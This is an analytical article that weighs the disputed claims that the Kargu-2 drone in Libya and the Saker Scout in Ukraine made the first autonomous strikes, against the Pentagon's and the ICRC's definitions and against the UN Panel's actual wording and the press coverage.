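# The Kargu-2 in Libya and the Saker Scout in Ukraine as claimed first autonomous strikes

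## What counts as an autonomous strike

The Kargu-2 and the Saker Scout are small drones that press reports have credited with the first autonomous strikes in war. An autonomous strike is an attack in which the weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and engages a target without further human action. The claim about the Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020 goes back to a United Nations report of March 2021, and the claim about the Scout in Ukraine in 2023 goes back to the drone's manufacturer. Nobody has been able to confirm either claim independently.

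The Turkish company STM builds the Kargu-2, a quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) that weighs about seven kilograms and can fly for half an hour. It is a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead, circles or waits over an area, and destroys itself in the attack. The Libyan claim concerns the fighting around Tripoli, the capital, which forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked in April 2019. In late March 2020 the forces of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord (GNA), backed by Turkey, went on the offensive, and by early June they had pushed Haftar's forces away from the city. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage in which the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which investigates breaches of the arms embargo for the Security Council, listed the Kargu-2 among the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" that attacked Haftar's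 retreating troops.

The Scout is also a quadcopter. It entered service with Ukrainian forces in September 2023, and in October its maker, Saker, said that it had already attacked on its own "on a small scale". Russia and Ukraine both jam radio signals heavily. Jamming breaks the data link, the radio connection that carries the drone's video to the operator and the operator's commands to the drone, and a drone that depends on this link often crashes before it reaches its target. A drone that can finish an attack without the link is therefore very useful in Ukraine, whether a person or the drone picked the target.

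### Two definitions

The US Department of Defense has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group but a model of tank is not, so an operator who tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain type has left the selection to the drone.

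A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target at the end, as long as a person decides which target to engage. The category also includes many "fire and forget" missiles that find their target only after launch, if their users take care that the seeker will probably detect only the intended target.

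The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants a treaty restricting such weapons, starts from the laws of war and reaches a similar definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors trigger a strike when they detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where. Autonomy in other functions, such as navigation or "locking on" to a pre-defined target, does not count under this definition.

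The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon excludes them from its directive. The Pentagon's definition also concerns what a weapon is capable of doing. But both definitions depend on who selects the target, and neither includes the data link as a criterion.

Whether a weapon selects its own targets does not depend on whether it has a communications link to an operator. Warships carry automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, usually while a sailor watches and can stop them. The ICRC still counts these guns as autonomous, and the Pentagon calls the type "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. Losing the link does not make a weapon autonomous either. In the 2012 version of the directive, the Pentagon required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, if it lost communications, must not select and engage targets that no authorised operator had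 chosen beforehand. A weapon can meet that requirement only if it can lose its link without starting to choose its own targets.

The line is less clear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the case of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance flight spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether a person still selected them, and the directive does not settle this. Its wording may also change soon, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Both drone claims predate that order, and the 2023 wording is precise enough to judge them.

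### The Bumblebee at Borysivka

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes in detail a strike that shows how much a drone can do on its own without meeting the definition. In 2025 a Ukrainian surveillance drone spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses at Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. A pilot tried twice to hit the warehouses with ordinary quadcopters, but Russian jammers stopped both. Another pilot, with the call sign Lipa, made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

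Lipa flew the drone by hand until one of its cameras showed the east side of a building. His navigator checked the picture against a digital map and confirmed that the building was the target. Lipa then flipped a switch to let the software take over. The drone lost its signal on the way down, but the software kept tracking the building, adjusted heading and speed, and flew the drone into an outer wall, where it exploded. A second drone filmed the impact. It was unclear whether the strike hurt any Russian soldiers.

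Two people picked the building, and software then steered the Bumblebee through the last part of the flight. After the signal dropped, nobody could have taken over. This is terminal guidance, in which software steers a drone through the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. The Pentagon lists it by name under semi-autonomous weapons. The ICRC's exclusion of "locking on" also means the strike doesn't count as autonomous, and the newspaper itself calls the Bumblebee semiautonomous.

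Terminal guidance has since entered mass production. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells a module called Underdog that fits onto other makers' drones. The pilot places a cursor over a building or vehicle and approves the attack, and the module then steers the drone to the target. Early versions had a range of 400 metres, which had grown to 2,000 by the summer of 2025. In a field test that The New York Times watched, the drone chased a car for half an hour as the car turned and dodged, and the pilot pulled the drone away just before impact. By the end of that year NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to units at the front. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) also treats flight without a live link as fairly common in Ukraine, and argues that the new element in any autonomous strike is the drone choosing the target.

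Some drones are harder to classify. Another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, has trained software to find a stationary object, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it without a pilot. A person has selected the target if the operator sends the drone to find a particular tank, but the drone selects it if the order is to hit any oil tank in the area. The hardware and the flight could be identical in both cases, with only the instructions differing.

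### The Harpy

The Israeli Harpy meets the definition, and it is decades older than the Kargu-2 and the Saker Scout. It looks like a cross between a missile and a small aeroplane, launches from the ground, and is built to destroy air-defence radars. According to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, it patrols an assigned area and attacks any hostile radar that someone switches on nearby. It can do this for up to nine hours. It is designed to wait because radar crews often turn their sets off to avoid drawing such weapons.

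Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes the Harpy, advertises it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for, identifies and attacks radars, and says crews can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location" (IAI, 2025). The second claim is more useful for the definition, because a crew that does not know where the radar is, or whether there is one, cannot have selected it. The crew has chosen only a class of object and an area. A Harpy sent against a single known radar, with no others around, does seem much like a fire-and-forget missile, but that comparison does not cover a Harpy on open-ended patrol. Just Security calls the weapon "arguably" autonomous in the Pentagon's sense.

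Sources differ on its age, but all place it long before the Kargu-2's reported use in Libya. IAI claims more than 40 years of operational experience, which would put the start in the mid-1980s, while Just Security dates its abilities from the early 1990s.

A weapon can be autonomous without machine learning, which means training software on examples instead of writing out its rules. A seeker that reacts to radar emissions is enough, and the ICRC says that an autonomous weapon may be technically rudimentary. A strike made after such weapons were in use can therefore be a "first" only under a narrower definition, and which strike was first depends on the criteria added.

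One possible condition for a "first" is that the weapon uses machine learning. This excludes the Harpy but not the Kargu-2, since STM advertises on-board learning algorithms. Another is that the weapon targets people. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) contrasts the two weapons on this point, describing the Kargu-2, unlike the Harpy, as an anti-personnel weapon that can select people by machine-learning classification. A third possible condition is that the strike killed someone. But on the ICRC's reading, anti-personnel mines already select human targets, and mines have killed many people, so neither of the last two conditions is enough by itself to make a strike a first. The claim in the headlines therefore depends on a machine-learning weapon having selected people as targets and, in the stronger versions, having killed them.

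There is a decent argument for caring about that combination. In an article from The Verge that Rešlová reproduces, the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn points out that a radar-seeking weapon is unlikely to mistake a child walking down the street for a target, because the child does not carry a high-powered radar. Software that recognises soldiers from camera images might make that mistake. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but it does not include machine learning in its definition of an autonomous weapon, because a user who cannot know what the weapon will strike faces the same legal problem with or without it. Jack McDonald of King's College London says in the Verge article that people have long argued over whether loitering munitions count as autonomous weapons, partly because the line between "autonomous" and "automated" has moved over the decades.

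### Capability and use

The claims about Libya and Ukraine concern particular attacks, but the definitions classify weapons. A weapon capable of selecting targets may never have done so in combat, and many systems have more than one mode. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes generally needs the same senior approval as a purely autonomous one, even if its crews only ever use the semi-autonomous mode.

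Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American defence company Anduril. These drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, and could plausibly run a whole mission alone. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still decides whether to attack each target the drone finds. The Altius might be an autonomous weapon based on its abilities, but it reportedly works as a semi-autonomous one in the field because its users have set it up that way.

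The Kargu-2 raises the same difficulty. STM advertises that its algorithms let the drone respond to targets such as a vehicle or a person, and the Lieber Institute notes that an operator can also fly it manually. McDonald concluded that the Kargu-2 is "open to being used in an autonomous way", but that "we don't necessarily know if it was" in Libya. A sales brochure is at most weak evidence that the drone can operate autonomously, since manufacturers describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. It is no evidence of what a particular drone did. Watching the drone would not help much either, because the two modes look alike from the ground.

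### Five questions

A report that a drone "attacked autonomously" bundles together several claims that need different evidence. It helps to take them one at a time.

1. **Was the weapon there?** Wreckage, photographs or delivery records can show this.

2. **Did it strike?** A drone can be in a country without anyone having used it in an attack, and where artillery and other aircraft were firing too, someone has to tie the damage to this weapon.

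3. **Was it out of an operator's control?** The test is whether a person was still steering the drone when it attacked, or could have called it off. A lost data link is relevant here.

4. **Did it choose the target?** Both definitions turn on this. An answer requires knowing what instructions the drone had and what its software did with them.

5. **Did anyone die?** Neither definition asks, and the Lieber Institute considers the debate over a first death misguided, since what matters in law is whether the weapon could tell soldiers from civilians and whether commanders used it lawfully. The question belongs here because so much of the press coverage was about killing.

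The Borysivka strike is unusually easy to check against the list because the unit that carried it out described it to a reporter. The Bumblebee was there, and it hit the building while its pilot was not controlling it. It did not choose the target, and nobody on the Ukrainian side knew whether anyone inside had died.

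## What the UN Panel reported about the Kargu-2 in Libya

The claim about the Kargu-2 comes from a few sentences in the UN's 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). Between October 2019 and January 2021, the Panel's six members investigated breaches of the UN sanctions on Libya, above all the arms embargo. Sending a Kargu-2 to Libya broke the embargo whether an operator steered the drone or it picked its own targets, so the Panel did not need to establish how the Kargu-2 worked in any given attack.

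The sentences come from a short account, in paragraphs 60 to 65, of how foreign weapons changed the war. At the end of 2019 Haftar's forces held the access routes into Tripoli and had air superiority over most of the country. Turkey then sent frigates, air-defence missiles, artillery, jammers, drones and military advisers to the GNA. After the GNA began its offensive, Turkish howitzers and rocket launchers fired on Haftar's ageing tanks and guns.

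In paragraph 63, the Panel reports that supply convoys and retreating troops were then "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aerial vehicles (larger armed drones such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2) "or" by lethal autonomous weapons systems "such as" the Kargu-2 and "other loitering munitions". It says the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it calls "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". In paragraph 64, the Panel adds that both kinds of weapon continually harassed the retreating troops and that together they were very effective against Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems.

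### Was the Kargu-2 there, and did it strike?

The best-supported part of the claim is that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. In its table of embargo violations in favour of the GNA, the Panel lists a transfer of the "STM Kargu-2 loitering munition", holds Turkey responsible and cites annex 30, a one-page infographic on the drone. The Panel explains that such infographics give the details and evidence for the major violations, so annex 30 is meant to support the finding about the transfer. The Panel also hedged when it was less sure of a weapon. In paragraph 63, it wrote that another Turkish drone, the Anka, was "probably" flying reconnaissance for the GNA, but it used no such qualifier there for the Kargu-2.

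It is less clear what the Kargu-2 hit. Paragraph 63 joins the two kinds of weapon with "or", so it would be true even if Bayraktars had carried out nearly all of the attacks, and "such as" makes the Kargu-2 one example of a class. Paragraph 64 joins them with "and", which suggests that the Panel believed both took part. But neither paragraph gives the place, date and target of any Kargu-2 strike. McDonald pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in the fighting, which makes it harder to tie casualties to any one system.

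The Panel's table also lists a Harpy, the radar-hunting weapon that meets both definitions of autonomy. The Panel says it was identified on 6 April 2020 and names no responsible state. The Panel does not say whether anyone launched a Harpy at Haftar's forces, but the phrase "other loitering munitions" could include one. If so, an attack by an autonomous weapon in Libya might not have involved the Kargu-2.

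The date of the supposed attack is also uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *STM* page gives 27 March 2020, as does *Terminators* (2025), The Signal's introduction to an interview about automated warfare. In the Panel's report, 27 March is the day the GNA's prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced the offensive. The drone attacks came "subsequently", on troops who were already retreating. The GNA regained the western coast in April and pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June, so the attacks probably happened in those weeks. A date in March is possible only if the retreat began within days of the announcement.

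The table gives 27 May 2020 for the Kargu-2, which is when the transfer was identified, and the drones could have arrived well before that. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reports that, according to the experts, the drone may have been operational since January 2020, but neither date is the date of an attack.

### Control and the choice of target

"Remotely engaged" could mean attacked by remote control or attacked from a distance. The second reading fits better, because the Panel later uses "remote air attacks" and "remote air technology" when discussing the GNA's air weapons in general. If so, the phrase doesn't indicate whether an operator was in control. The AI Incident Database's summary, in which the GNA's side allegedly used the drone "remotely", seems to reflect the first reading, since that would be an odd word for a weapon acting on its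 own.

The phrase about data connectivity is more informative, but it describes what the drones needed, and a weapon that does not require a link may still have one. Its operator may be watching the video and ready to call off the attack. The Verge's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?* concluded that it was unclear whether the attacks took place without connectivity. The Panel's two paragraphs mention jamming only by the GNA's side, which used a Turkish system called Koral to disable Haftar's drones. They give no reason to think the Kargu-2's operators had lost their link, as drone pilots in Ukraine often do.

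"Programmed" means that someone gave the drones instructions beforehand, but it doesn't specify what those instructions were. They might have been to hit one truck that an operator had marked, or any truck on a certain road. The drone would have selected the target only in the second case. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, treats programming as a form of human control and concludes that the drones were "probably not quite killer robots". This is a stricter test for autonomy than the Pentagon's or the ICRC's definition. A Harpy is autonomous under both definitions, even though its crew gives it instructions before launch.

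The best evidence that the drones chose their targets is the word "find" in the Panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" capability. A crew can leave a "fire and forget" missile alone after launch, and "find" suggests that the weapon also looks for its target. But many semi-autonomous missiles also find their target only after launch. Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021), an NPR story, explained the phrase as a weapon that can guide itself to its target once fired. This is terminal guidance, which the Bumblebee also had at Borysivka. Even on the strongest reading, the word "capability" means that the phrase describes something the drones could do and doesn't establish that they did it.

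The Panel probably meant that the drones searched for targets themselves, since it would otherwise have had little reason to call them lethal autonomous weapons systems. But it does not define that term in paragraphs 63 and 64, and it calls the same drone a loitering munition in the table and the annex. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations wrote on Twitter, in a post quoted by The Verge, that loitering munitions had been on the battlefield for a while and that only the UN's name for them was new.

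### What the Panel's account rests on

The sentence about programming has no footnote. The next sentence, on the Koral jammer, is footnoted "Confidential source". A note to the heading of the whole passage lists the material behind all six paragraphs: confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, the Panel's own analysis, two publications by research institutes on Turkey's role in the war, and commentary on social media. Readers cannot tell from these notes which source, if any, described how the drones were programmed. The source matters because an officer who had worked with the drones could have known this, while someone posting about the battle on social media most likely could not.

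The Panel says that it kept to the highest achievable standard of proof and relied on corroborated evidence. But the pandemic restricted travel, and the Panel visited Libya in late November 2020, more than five months after Haftar's forces had left the Tripoli area. Turkey, which supplied the drones, was one of three states that either did not answer the Panel's questions about arms supplies or answered without detail. Haftar's side, whose forces the drones attacked, also stopped replying.

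A French commentary, Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, argues that the Panel could hardly have established full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals. This is a little too strong, because a well-placed military source could have told the Panel how crews set the drones up. Intercepts would not have settled the matter either, since a drone that sends no radio signals may still be attacking a target that a person chose before launch. But the commentary is right that evidence gathered mainly from a distance is a weak basis for a statement about software. The Panel issued a correction on 18 May 2021, just as the press was beginning to notice the passage, but it only replaced a table row about the Panel's correspondence with Italy and did not change the passage on the Kargu-2.

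### Did anyone die?

The "significant casualties" in paragraph 64 must be losses of Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, although The Verge took the phrase to refer to Haftar's troops. Just after mentioning the Pantsirs, the Panel writes, "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role". Troops cannot be used in that role, in which a Pantsir crew looks for aircraft with cameras and leaves the radar off. Some crew members may well have died, but the Panel gives no figure and does not say which weapon destroyed which system.

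The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) noted that the Panel did not say whether there were any casualties, and The Independent reported that it had not gone into detail about them. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said the Panel had implied that soldiers were probably killed. That is a fair inference about the retreat as a whole, because armed drones that attack convoys and fleeing troops for weeks are likely to kill some soldiers. But it does not show that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, let alone that one did so after choosing its own target.

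### How the hedges disappeared

The first reports were cautious. In May 2021, Kallenborn wrote about the passage in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in an article titled *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly*. The headline of David Hambling's New Scientist story was that drones "may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time". The Verge traced the mainstream coverage to Hambling's story and found that later headlines dropped its caution, including one that read "For the First Time, Drones Autonomously Attacked Humans".

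Some outlets changed the meaning of the Panel's report by cutting words from it. On 29 May, Axios opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had "attacked soldiers during a civil conflict in Libya", and only then added "if confirmed". It quoted the Panel as writing "hunted down and ... engaged", omitting the word "remotely". CNET's version, which survives in an extract in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, made a more serious cut. Its quotation runs straight from "remotely engaged by" to "lethal autonomous weapons systems", omitting the reference to ordinary armed drones and the word "or", so the Panel appears to say that autonomous weapons carried out the attacks.

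NPR, by contrast, softened its headline. The story's web address still refers to a "first battlefield killing", from an earlier headline. The later headline said only that, according to the UN, a drone "with a mind of its own" had been used in combat. NPR also noted that the Panel did not explicitly report any deaths. The New York Times used "may have" in both its headline and its first sentence on 3 June. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) said the incident would be a debut for killer robots "if confirmed".

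Some news articles attributed details to the UN that are not in paragraphs 63 and 64. *Was artificial intelligence drone deployed to kill in Libya*, in the Ugandan newspaper The Observer, said the UN had reported "swarm attacks" by Kargu-2s. The idea may have come from STM, since Gizmodo Australia's description of the company's product mentioned that users can link several Kargus into a swarm. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* said the Panel had stated that the drones were programmed in "autonomous mode" to attack vehicles without further human intervention. The Panel wrote only that they did not require data connectivity, which is a much weaker claim.

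Some articles also attributed the possibility of a death to the UN, although the Panel had not raised it. In *An autonomous robot may have already killed people*, Dawes wrote that autonomous weapons may have killed human beings for the first time "according to" the UN report. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) went further and said that, according to the UN, the Kargu-2 had contributed to the casualties. It also quotes Kallenborn, who was by then at the university, as saying that nobody knew whether the drone had attacked people autonomously.

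Shorter retellings left out most of the doubt. The Futures Centre wrote that the Kargu-2 had autonomously "hunted down" and attacked "a person", although the Panel had described convoys and retreating troops. The AI Incident Database lists Libyan soldiers as harmed, but keeps the word "allegedly" in its title. Four years after the first reports, The Signal opened with a scene set in Tripoli on a specific date and called the operation the "first known case" of killer robots sent to track, target and kill people. It omitted the earlier qualifier "if confirmed", though it cited no evidence newer than the Panel's report.

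Franke told The New York Times that the Panel had not said how independently the drone acted, how much human oversight there was or what effect it had on the fighting. She added that Libya did not look like a groundbreaking moment, because several manufacturers already claimed that their loitering munitions could act autonomously. This is a good objection to calling the attack the first autonomous strike, but it doesn't settle whether the attack was autonomous, which was unclear to Franke too.

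### STM's denial and STM's advertising

STM did not respond when The New York Times asked for comment. It later denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 to attack targets autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. According to the headline, STM denied the capability, but in the article's opening it denied only the use. That denial could be true even if the drone had a fully autonomous mode that its crews left switched off.

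A denial of the capability is hard to reconcile with STM's marketing. The web address of the company's product page describes the Kargu as an "autonomous tactical multi-rotor attack UAV" (unmanned aerial vehicle). The New York Times and Gizmodo Australia report that STM offered autonomous and manual modes. In one of the company's promotional films, described by The Verge, the drone homes in on a mannequin standing in a group.

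STM's advertising and its denial may be consistent if "autonomous" in the brochure means that the drone flies its route and follows a target without a pilot at the controls, after an operator has picked that target. STM's claim that its algorithms "respond against" vehicles and people is vague enough to cover this. The film's shot of the dive cannot show whether someone had marked the mannequin first. If an operator still had to pick the target in autonomous mode, the Kargu-2 had terminal guidance and STM's denial was accurate, though its advertising overstated the drone's autonomy.

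STM's advertising and its later denial also both served its interests. It first wanted to sell an advanced weapon, and then wanted to avoid being known as the maker of the first killer robot, used in a country under a UN arms embargo. The advertising is somewhat better evidence of what the drone could do, since customers can test it before they buy. The denial is weak evidence of how it was used in Libya, because only the crews and whoever gave them orders knew that.

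Kallenborn was more cautious than many of the stories that quoted him. He told The New York Times that someone had clearly used the drone in the conflict, but that it was unclear whether the drone had selected targets autonomously or harmed anyone while doing so. He thought the Panel "heavily implies, but does not state" that it did. McDonald read the same passage more sceptically. The George Mason article quotes Kallenborn as saying "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people", although "we know the weapon can".

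The first half of that claim is well supported. The second half is probably right, but the public evidence doesn't justify stating it so confidently, since what outsiders knew of the Kargu-2's abilities came largely from STM. Kallenborn thought the open question was whether a single operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against people, and he expected this to be difficult to verify.

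## What Saker said about the Scout in Ukraine

The claim about the Scout came from its manufacturer, Saker, unlike the claim about the Kargu-2, which UN investigators made and that drone's manufacturer denied. According to DroneXL (2023), Saker started in 2021 with cheap AI products for small businesses, such as drones for protecting crops, and turned to military work after the Russian invasion.

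### The Scout's official role

On 4 September 2023, the Ukrainian defence ministry announced that it had approved the Scout for the armed forces. *Ukraine's Armed Forces will use SAKER SCOUT drones with AI* (Mazurenko, 2023) quotes the announcement, which describes a reconnaissance drone whose software recognises enemy equipment, even under camouflage, and immediately sends the coordinates to a command post "for making the appropriate decision". The ministry gave the drone's range as up to 10 kilometres.

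The system also includes several first-person-view (FPV) drones, which the Scout helps to direct. These are cheap attack drones that a pilot flies into a target while watching the video through goggles. The Scout can also connect to Delta, the command software Ukrainian forces use to share what their drones, satellites and reconnaissance units have seen.

Other Ukrainian descriptions match the ministry's. In Espreso TV's *Saker Scout AI drone opens era of powerful changes on battlefield*, Valerii Riabykh of the consultancy Defense Express says the Scout's main task is to enter an area, recognise a target and send attack drones there. In 2022 the developers told a Polish publication that their software might find several targets at once, "leaving the final decision to the commanding officers", according to an article Kyiv Post published when the ministry approved the drone.

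None of this rules out an autonomous attack. Riabykh also said that the drones in the system could identify and destroy targets independently. The Scout can drop bombs as well as look for targets. According to Kyiv Post, each drone carries up to four munitions and releases them from about 100 metres. The first bomb is typically a test to help aim the second, so in ordinary use a person is probably watching where the bombs land.

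Saker's product list on the NATO Exhibition website includes a control station where an operator "confirms targets" and an on-board computer with "autonomous capabilities" for "engaging the enemy". The description of the computer is about as vague as STM's advertising for the Kargu-2, since it could also describe terminal guidance.

### The October 2023 articles

New Scientist's *Ukrainian AI attack drones may be killing without human oversight*, published on 13 October 2023, reported the claim that the Scout had attacked on its own. The Decoder's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered autonomous attack drone* summarises the article. A crew can fly the Scout by hand, use it for reconnaissance or send it out as an autonomous attack drone. Its software can identify 64 types of military object, and it carries three kilograms of explosives up to 12 kilometres, slightly further than the ministry's figure.

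Four days later, Forbes published an article by David Hambling, whose 2021 New Scientist story had brought the Libyan claim to the mainstream press. According to Robophilosophy's summary, *Autonomously Attacking Drones*, Ukrainian developers confirmed to Hambling that Scouts were striking Russian forces autonomously. The drones could work under radio jamming and navigate by landmarks without GPS, and Saker kept updating the software to detect new kinds of object. DroneXL's longer summary adds that crews had used the autonomous mode very little, and that Scouts also find targets for FPV teams, who check each target themselves before attacking. This target-finding role is much closer to the one the ministry described.

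Saker said this had happened "on a small scale", but retellings differ on what the phrase described. The Decoder wrote that the company was testing the autonomous mode on a small scale. According to a summary of a later article by Paul Scharre, a researcher on autonomous weapons, Saker officials said the drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. A test could mean a flight against a derelict tank on a firing range, but the second version is more likely because The Decoder also reported that Ukraine was using the mode on the battlefield. None of the retellings gives a number of attacks.

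### The five questions

The ministry's approval is good evidence that Ukrainian forces had the Scout, but it is far less clear that one hit anything in autonomous mode. None of the accounts gives a date, place or military unit for such an attack, or points to a video of one. DroneXL wrote that Scouts had already proved they could destroy heavy tanks, but DailyAI's *Drones are killing Russian soldiers autonomously in Ukraine* (2023) credits this record to similar remote-controlled drones.

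The accounts also leave open whether anyone could have stopped the attacks, since a drone that can keep working when jammed may still have a link to an operator.

The claim about the Scout is more specific than the UN Panel's on the choice of target. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?* explains that the Scout has two autonomous modes: in one it searches an area and reports what it finds, and in the other it identifies targets and attacks them. A crew using the second mode lets the drone choose a particular tank, much as a Harpy's crew lets it choose a particular radar, so such attacks would be autonomous under both the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions.

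But "autonomous" often means less than this in Ukraine. In 2024, Paul Mozur and Adam Satariano reported in The New York Times (republished by the NZ Herald) that "autonomous drones" had already hit Russian targets, but added that a pilot still had to lock these drones onto a target. Saker may have used the word just as loosely. Accounts of the Scout's attack mode suggest otherwise, though they describe what the drone could do rather than a specific attack.

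Nobody has confirmed a death from the Scout's attacks. According to The Decoder, the Scout attacked only objects such as tanks, not people, and there were no confirmed casualties. New Scientist's "may be killing" was an inference from the fact that tanks usually have crews, who may die when a bomb destroys the tank. DailyAI called such deaths "almost certain" while admitting that official data was lacking, and its headline stated them as fact. The inference that someone died would be safe if there had been hundreds of attacks, but it is much weaker for a handful, because a bomb can miss, a crew can survive, and a parked or abandoned vehicle may be empty.

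Unmanned Airspace called the point about deaths "somewhat spurious", because any artillery shell or mortar bomb has similar effects. This is a fair answer to headlines about killing without a direct order, since nobody commands a shell at the moment of impact. But a gunner chooses where to aim and knows roughly where the shell will land. A crew that sends a Scout to attack any tanks it finds doesn't know which tank it will hit, where the strike will happen, or whether the Scout will find a tank at all.

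### "First confirmed use"

According to The Decoder, New Scientist described the Scout's attacks as the first confirmed use of a "killer robot". Straight Arrow News' *Autonomous kill* said drones that decide on their own to strike were new "for all humanity", based on what developers had "confirmed to Forbes". Unmanned Airspace pointed out that nobody had proved the Libyan case, and suggested that the Ukrainian claim to be first might therefore be partly true.

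Robophilosophy's wording, "first acknowledged use", is more accurate than calling the use confirmed, because the confirmation came from the company that built the drone rather than from a second source. The Decoder also wrote that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, had confirmed the use of AI drones in July 2023. But Fedorov said only that AI would help drones recognise and then destroy Russian targets, which is also true of a drone whose pilot approves every attack.

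Saker had a commercial reason to make the claim. It had won official approval a month earlier and was promoting a future in which the steps from finding a target to striking it would run "at machine-speed, with minimal human involvement". But "on a small scale" is a modest phrase for a sales pitch, and a company that works closely with front-line units could well know how they use its drones. Saker's statement is better evidence of use than STM's brochure, but it still comes from a single interested party.

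Later coverage was more alarming but offered no new evidence. In early 2024, Defence Connect's *Out of the loop* suggested that the Scout's approval might have "quietly removed" human intervention from the war. It then repeated the ministry's description that the drone sends coordinates to a command post, where people decide what to do.

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, had told Forbes in October that operational pressures would probably push both sides towards autonomous weapons. He returned to Saker's claim in Foreign Affairs in February 2024. According to CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), which summarises the article, nobody had independently verified the claim, but the technology needed to build such a weapon "certainly exists". This seems right, because a drone that can recognise a tank, fly without GPS and drop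 a bomb needs little more to attack without human approval. But the summary goes too far when it describes the Scout as deciding "who to kill", since the drone's stated targets were vehicles.

### How autonomous Ukrainian drones became

Autonomous attack drones were not common by 2025, although one might expect them to be if Ukrainian forces had a working one in 2023. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published in June 2025 by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found that neither side had used AI drones at scale. Drones with machine vision could memorise the image of a target and follow it, but they could not reliably tell targets apart without people. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as critical in decisions to attack.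 Janes reported that the operator typically selects the target.

Even following a chosen target was difficult. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War had tested machine vision for almost two years and still called it "raw" in May 2025. FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away, and the drones had trouble following moving ones. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3, a loitering munition with similar software, locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

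The main obstacle seems to have been distrust of the software. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an expert who had spoken to several branches of the Ukrainian military said that recognition software had once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the soldiers concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. The expert also said that a drone with one chip for recognising targets and another for flying could already find a target and decide to strike it. The military did not allow this because there were too many false positives. Ukraine also bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, according to Tom's Hardware.

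The Scout's stated targets would have made some of these mistakes less likely, since a tank is easier to recognise than a soldier's uniform. But both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so recognising a type of tank doesn't show whose it is. A careful crew would have used the autonomous mode only where it was sure that every vehicle was Russian. That would fit with the mode existing in 2023 but rarely being used.

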